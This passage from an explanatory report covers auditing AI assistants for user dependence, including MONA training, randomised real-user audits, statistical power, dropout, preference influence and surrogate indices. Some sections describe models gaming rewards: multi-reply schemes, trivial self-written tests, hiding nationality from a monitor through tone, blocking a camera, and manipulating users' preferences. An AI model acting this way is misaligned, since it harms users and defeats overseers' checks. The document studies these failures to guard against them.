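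In four simulated tasks, including traffic control and insulin dosing, the method matched or beat every alternative tested. The preferences were computed from the simulation's true reward, so each was available immediately. With a harm predictor, developers would have to wait for outcomes from users of both assistants before making each comparison. In the insulin task, training for longer on the repaired reward eventually made the policy worse, so even a refitted predictor needs continued checking.

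### MONA and schemes that take several replies

The examples so far involve gaming within a single reply, but an assistant can also learn a scheme that spans several replies. Suppose the predictor lowers its forecast when a user mentions plans with other people. On Monday, the assistant gets the lonely man to promise that he'll see people soon. On Friday, it asks about his plans, he repeats the promise, and the forecast falls. Ordinary reinforcement learning can credit Monday's reply for Friday's lower forecast and so strengthen both replies.

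MONA, or Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, removes that credit. Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind reward each step with

r_I + r_A,

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later. Rewards from later steps don't count. Monday's reply then scores well only if the overseer thinks on Monday that getting a vague promise will help the man.

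The researchers compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three artificial settings. In one, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Ordinary training led it to write tests that were correct but trivial, and its code did badly on proper tests. The model trained with MONA earned less of the measured reward but wrote better code.

In the loan setting, nationality perfectly predicted the correct decision in the invented data, and a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model first summarised each application, then made its decision from the summary alone. With ordinary training, the model learned to describe identical finances more harshly for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and to base its decision on the tone. MONA prevented this, and also prevented an agent in a simple grid world from blocking a camera to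 collect a reward twice.

MONA may lose good strategies that the overseer can't foresee. Farquhar and colleagues considered it probably unnecessary for the systems of early 2025 and advised more monitoring first. But they suggest it may be preferable to the usual KL penalty in some cases, because the penalty limits how much the new policy differs from the original, which isn't directly related to how dangerous the new policy is or how hard it is to supervise.

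MONA does not prevent gaming that takes only a single reply. Farquhar and colleagues give sycophancy as an example, and adding "maybe call a friend" to a reply is another. If the overseer is a harm predictor that gives that line a good score, the assistant is rewarded immediately.

The source of the approval also matters. When Farquhar and colleagues based it on the outcome of running a frozen model forward from each step, the hidden use of nationality returned. They therefore want the overseer to approve steps based on whether they look sensible, without observing their consequences. This conflicts with Anderson and colleagues' proposal to reward downstream results, and with simulated follow-ups like those in *RLHS*. Observing outcomes can correct an overseer's mistaken beliefs about what helps users, but rewarding them can also reinforce schemes that the overseer doesn't understand.

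A very accurate forecaster could be a poor overseer for a similar reason. Farquhar and colleagues imagine a prediction market that supplies the approval in the loan setting. Traders might spot the nationality hidden in a summary and correctly forecast a high reward without mentioning that the model was cheating. A harm predictor trained on questionnaires could likewise learn that a man who hears every night how far he has come will later tick "no regrets". It would correctly forecast his answer and therefore approve of telling him so.

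## Following real users after training

An assistant can pass every test based on a forecast without helping its users. A real-user audit compares the measured well-being of users of two policies days or weeks later. It is slow, but developers need one only before a major change.

### Setting up the audit

The auditor invites a random sample of users, explains that they may get either of two versions of the assistant, and asks for their consent. Those who agree answer a first set of questionnaires. The auditor then randomly assigns each of them to the new policy or to a control group that stays on the old one, without telling them which. Both policies stay frozen until the last follow-up, because otherwise the study would measure a series of assistants instead of the one the developer wants to release.

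Before the assignment, the auditor publishes the main outcome, the follow-up dates and the method of analysis. Even with no real effect, a developer who tests ten unrelated outcomes at the 5% level has a 40% chance of finding at least one that looks significant.

The follow-up has to continue after the novelty wears off. Kirk and colleagues' month-long trial is a good model for the questionnaires and their timing. In that trial, warm assistants improved people's mood during conversations by about 2.5 percentage points more than cold ones, but this benefit shrank over the sessions. Assistants can change over time too. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 asked fewer follow-up questions over four weeks, and warns that averages from the first week can miss what happens in the fourth. Following up after one week, four weeks and three months would be reasonable.

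The analysis compares everyone assigned to one policy with everyone assigned to the other, including people who stopped using the assistant on the second day. If the new assistant's advice drives lonely users to another company's chatbot, the remaining users will look healthier on average even though nobody's life has improved.

*Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI* (Van Swearingen, Hull and colleagues, 2026) measured how users of Ash, a mental health chatbot, changed over their first four weeks. It had no control group, so any improvement is hard to interpret. People often look for help when they feel worst, and many would have improved anyway. Other audits involve no users. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026), a language model plays the user in conversations of at most ten turns with nine chatbots.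 This tests the chatbots' replies but can't show how those replies affect people.

### Measuring dependence, loneliness and regret

*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) recommends measuring separately how the system behaves, how people use it, and how they fare. An assistant may agree with users less, which is a change in behaviour, or users may ask it for less advice, which is a change in use, but neither shows that users are better off.

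| Measure | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire on emotional dependence | Attachment to the assistant | Practical reliance, and attachment the user doesn't notice or admit |
| Questionnaire on problematic use | Difficulty cutting down | Users who have never tried to cut down |
| Questionnaire on loneliness | How lonely the user feels | Whether the assistant has replaced other people |
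| Question about regret | Harm the user recognises | Harm the user hasn't noticed or has come to accept |
| Usage records | Long or late conversations | Use of other assistants, and whether the use is worthwhile |
| Diary or phone record of social contact | Calls made and evenings spent with others | Whether the user enjoyed the contact |

The four-week trial in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* used published scales for the first three. A developer who uses the same scales can compare new results with earlier ones, but no single scale covers every part of dependence. A programmer who spends six hours a day with an assistant might find it easy to cut down and have given up nothing for it, while a man who uses it for one hour has given something up if he used to spend that hour singing in a choir.

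The main outcome could therefore count a user as dependent if their use has not fallen and they either report difficulty cutting down or have lost a set amount of contact with other people. Any threshold will be somewhat arbitrary, which is another reason to publish it in advance.

The auditor can ask users about regret directly. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long Term User Value* (2025) recommends external surveys of regret and loss of self-control to check whether social media feeds serve users' long-term preferences. Widespread regret is good evidence that something has gone wrong, but a lack of regret is weaker evidence that things have gone well, for reasons discussed below.

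### How many users the audit needs

Suppose the true rates of dependence are p₁ with the old policy and p₂ with the new one. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% two-sided level, each group needs about

7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

users, where 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)². The table applies this to three falls from the earlier examples: the one that the training predictor forecast, the one that the held-out predictor forecast, and the real one in the version where the suggestion helped slightly.

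| Fall in dependence | Users per group | Users per group if 20% drop out |
|---|---|---|
| 18% to 10% | 290 | 360 |
| 18% to 15% | 2,400 | 3,000 |
| 18% to 17.2% | 35,600 | 44,500 |

Halving the difference to be detected roughly quadruples the number of users needed. Participants in the OpenAI and MIT trial received $100 each. At that rate, and before allowing for dropout, paying both groups would cost about $58,000 for the first audit, $480,000 for the second and $7.1 million for the third.

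An audit can therefore refute a false claim of a large fall in dependence with a few hundred users per group. If dependence is really 18% in both groups, an audit with 290 users in each would measure the difference with a margin of error of about six percentage points, so a result near zero would rule out a fall of eight points. For an 80% chance of ruling it out, each group needs about 360 users. But a result near zero would also be compatible with a real fall or rise of three points.

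Studies that compare questionnaire scores need fewer users than studies that compare yes-or-no outcomes, but this helps only if the questionnaire measures the harm in question. Detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations in loneliness takes about 1,570 users per group. If scores at the start and end correlate at 0.80, as life satisfaction scores did over about a month in one study, adjusting for the starting score cuts this to about 565.

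### When users come to approve of the harm

Suppose the new assistant leaves actual dependence at 18% but makes dependent users less likely to recognise it. The share of dependent users who say they have trouble cutting down or see less of other people falls from 80% with the old assistant to 45% with the new one. Reported dependence then falls from 14.4% to 8.1% of all users, and an audit with about 390 users per group would probably find the fall statistically significant. Random assignment doesn't prevent this error, because the assistant did cause the difference in the answers. Adding users would only make the false conclusion that actual dependence fell look more certain.

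The users needn't be lying. The man who has given up his choir may sincerely feel that a nightly conversation is company enough. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies the problem that AI systems can change people's preferences. In one example, Alice asks her assistant to help her eat healthily. The assistant has learned that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than nagging, so it supports her unhealthy eating. She ends up content, but when she made the request she might have been horrified by this outcome.

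In their model, θ stands for a person's state of mind, including preferences, beliefs and emotions, and R_θ is how a person in that state scores what the assistant does. The assistant can affect θ, so the same events can get different scores depending on the person's state of mind when judging them. In another example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories and scores the first one at −100. Seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores each one at +100. If the assistant shows him five, his scores at the time add up to 300, compared with 0 for leaving him alone. If he judges all five after he has changed, the total is 500.

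A regret survey asks people to judge an assistant after it may have changed what they want. Relying on this later judgment is attractive because people often understand events better in hindsight, but Carroll and colleagues warn that it gives an AI system "carte blanche" to influence people. A harm predictor trained on regret surveys would have the same flaw.

One remedy is to judge the outcome by what the user wanted at the start. When the audit begins, the man could write down what he wants from the next three months, such as staying in the choir and ringing his sister every week, and the auditor could later check whether he did. Carroll and colleagues object that this can lock people into their old preferences. A therapy chatbot that serves a patient's initial wishes may reinforce the thinking that the patient needed to question. The man might also have left the choir for a good reason,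 such as starting a relationship.

Another remedy is to judge by the preferences that the person would have developed without the AI system. Nobody can observe these preferences in someone who has used it, but an auditor could ask a group of people without an assistant to judge anonymous accounts of how participants spent the month. The old policy's users would be worse judges, since the old assistant may have influenced them too. The drawback is that teaching and therapy are supposed to change people in ways that would not have happened otherwise.

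Carroll and colleagues also propose accepting influence only if every version of the person that could result would consider the outcome at least as good as the assistant doing nothing. An audit could approximate this by counting an improvement only when the user's original goals, later report and actual behaviour all agree. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, including these, and find that each either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious, and the strictest may allow only inaction. Excessive caution matters less in an audit than in training, because an auditor who finds that the measures disagree can interview some of the users instead of combining the measures into one score.

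### Dropout, rare harm and vulnerable users

Dropout alone can make dependence appear to fall. In the worked example, 35% of users have friends and a 5% risk of dependence, while the other 65% have a 25% risk. Suppose the new assistant changes nobody's risk, but half of the users without friends don't answer the final questionnaire. Dependence among those who answer is then 14.6% instead of 18%. An audit with thousands of users could report this as a real fall of more than three points.

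Longer follow-ups lose more users. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and tried to survey them again about a year later. Only 439 (37%) responded, and 108 of those had stopped using chatbots. A questionnaire shown only inside a chatbot app would have missed the people who quit, and they may include both users who recovered and users who had the worst experience.

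The researchers used a Heckman correction, which models who returns and adjusts the results. This correction depends on assumptions about why people leave, so calculating the best and worst cases is more cautious. If 10% of each group is missing and the remaining users show a fall from 18% to 15%, the true change could range from a fall of about 13 percentage points to a rise of about 7. To narrow this range, the auditor can contact participants outside the app, pay them whether or not they keep using it, and phone a random sample of those who don't answer.

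Severe harm may be too rare for any practical audit to detect. Showing that a new policy had raised the rate of an event from 1 in 10,000 users to 2 in 10,000 would take about 235,000 users per group. Even if none of 3,000 users had such an event, the true rate could be about 1 in 1,000. Developers therefore also need a way to collect and investigate reports of serious harm from all users.

Harm to a small, identifiable group is easier to detect. The policy in Williams and colleagues' simulations treated 2% of users differently from the rest. If a similar policy raised dependence among that 2% from 25% to 45%, an audit could detect the change with about 86 of them in each group. A random sample would need 4,300 users per group to include that many, so the auditor should recruit extra people who are lonely or already rely heavily on the assistant. But the policy may single out users by a cue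 that nobody thought to ask about. Searching every possible subgroup afterwards would produce false alarms, so any surprising result needs a second audit.

### Consent, privacy and independence

Keeping people on the old policy is easy to justify when nobody knows whether the new one is better, and a lower forecast of harm isn't enough to settle that. But withholding a proven fix, such as a correction to how the assistant responds to suicidal users, would be wrong, so the developer should make that change in both groups. The new policy may also prove harmful, as the drugs did in CAST, so an independent committee should review the results during the audit and be able to stop it.

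The OpenAI and MIT trial had ethics board approval, preregistered research questions and participants' explicit consent to analyse their individual data. Participants in an audit that includes transcripts, a social diary and phone records need at least as much protection. The auditor can record the number of calls but not their content, store names separately from answers, and delete the transcripts after a fixed period. Some people will still refuse, and they may differ from those who agree, so the results won't necessarily apply to them.

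Transcripts also contain information about people who never consented, such as the man's sister. The undated Tech Policy Press article *We need a new kind of research for the AI generation* describes a similar problem with social media data, where one user's consent doesn't cover everyone in their network. It adds that Meta once disabled researchers' access to its products, and that chatbot providers did not yet fall under the European rules that give researchers access to platform data.

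Transcripts are worth the effort because they can help explain a result. According to *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026), few studies have measured what an assistant does turn by turn and connected it to how users fare. Without that connection, an audit might show that users became lonelier but not which change in the replies to investigate.

The developer has a stake in the audit, so someone else should control the random assignment, hold the outcome data and have the right to publish the results, whatever they are. The developer should receive individual outcomes only after the analysis is complete, if at all. If the developer trains on those outcomes, the next policy needs an audit with new participants.

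### Can early outcomes stand in for later ones?

Online services often want to know a change's effect over months after an experiment lasting a week or two. One method, the surrogate index, combines several early outcomes into a forecast of a later one. In Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, the forecast is

μ(S, X) = E[Y | S, X],

where S stands for the early outcomes, X for what researchers knew about the person beforehand, and Y for the later outcome. Researchers estimate the formula from old records and then compare its average between the two groups in a new experiment.

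The result equals the long-term effect if three conditions hold. Assignment in the experiment must be random, or as good as random once researchers adjust for X. The treatment must affect the later outcome only through the early ones. The link between early and later outcomes must be the same in the old records as in the new experiment. Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job training programme in California. They set aside the long-term results from one site, built the index from three others, and found that employment over the first six quarters was enough to estimate the effect on employment over nine years. The estimate's standard errors were 35% smaller than those from the real long-term data.

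A harm predictor uses a similar formula, but its input is a conversation, and the assistant writes half of it. The inputs in California were early events in people's lives, such as getting a job. In the worked example, the last two conditions both fail. An index of what users do in the first two weeks, such as how often they see friends, would be harder for the assistant to game by changing its wording.

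Yang, Eckles and colleagues (2020), in *Targeting for long-term outcomes*, went further and used a surrogate index to choose a policy. Their first experiment covered about 45,000 digital subscribers to *The Boston Globe*, 806 of whom received a discount from $6.93 to $4.99 a week for eight weeks. The team used an index built from six months of payments and reading habits to decide which subscribers should get discounts. After 18 months, they compared the index's forecasts with actual revenue, counting every subscriber in their assigned group, whether or not they had opened the email about the discount.

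The index's estimate of the discount's effect was statistically indistinguishable from the effect on 18-month revenue, and using the index to choose who got discounts produced more revenue than offering none. Choosing by early revenue alone produced no detectable gain. An index built from only the first month failed, probably because the discount was still running and nobody had yet gone back to full price.

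The policy learned from the index earned an estimated $8 less per subscriber than one learned from the real 18-month revenue, with a 95% interval from $24 less to $5 more. The two may have performed equally well, but the experiment doesn't establish this. Yang and colleagues also describe how their method could fail. If only devoted subscribers read certain sections, and an intervention gets other people to read them, reading those sections no longer predicts loyalty in the same way. The suggestion to see friends fails for the same reason. But the *Globe*'s policy could only choose whether to offer a discount, while an assistant can try any wording that improves its score.

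*Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) compared an index based on the first 14 days with results after 63 days, in 200 Netflix experiments with 1,098 test groups. The two led to the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time. That figure makes the index look more accurate than it was, because about 79% of the groups showed no significant effect at 63 days. Of the changes that looked beneficial on the index, 79% were significantly beneficial at 63 days, and none were significantly harmful. They made up 65% of all the changes that were significantly beneficial at 63 days. The later outcome was a daily average that included the first 14 days, so the index already contained more than a fifth of the outcome it was used to forecast.

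*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the views of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. The experts mostly agreed that effects seldom change direction over time, but changes to content quality were one exception. When Facebook stopped using several quality signals to rank the feeds of a random group of users, their activity was higher after a month but lower after two years. Changing an assistant's replies seems more like changing content quality than moving a button, so early results may be less reliable for assistants.

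One participant also described how a team could game a surrogate. If engagement after 7 days has predicted engagement after 60, a team might send notifications every seven days, and the early measure would no longer predict the later one. The paper concludes that nothing can replace a well-run long-term experiment, and that even a few are valuable for checking a surrogate. Most of the later outcomes in this research were use or revenue, so a developer worried about dependence would need to validate the method again, because continued use may be part of the harm.

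### Proposals for auditing assistants

The most detailed proposal for this kind of audit concerns social media feeds. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* (2025) calls for platforms to exempt a group of users from design changes for at least 12 months, publish the aggregate results and submit them to independent audit. It also calls for them to measure and disclose harm to at-risk groups. The same design could apply to assistants with few changes, with the exempt users as the control group. The main difficulty is that a year is a long time to keep an old assistant running, and if the exempt users miss many updates, the comparison would measure only the combined effect of those updates.

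Proposals for assistants cover parts of the same process. Georgetown Law (2025) recommends that companies publish controlled experiments that measure the risk of sycophancy by comparing short and long memory, and that they share child safety assessments with independent auditors. The memory experiments could become audits of real users if they also tracked participants' loneliness and social contact. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of undesirable social behaviour in chatbots, calls for studies that follow real users' welfare and dependence over time.

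Some proposals would give regulators a larger role. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) argues that companies have not shown enough commitment to voluntarily confirming safety, and recommends legislation that requires transparency and supports independent oversight. Brookings' *From bans to recalls* (2026) proposes that regulators approve new companion chatbots before release and have the power to recall those already on the market. Before approval, an audit of a few hundred users could test a company's claim of a large benefit. Recall decisions would also need reports from the whole user population, because the harms that most clearly justify a recall may be too rare to appear in the audit.
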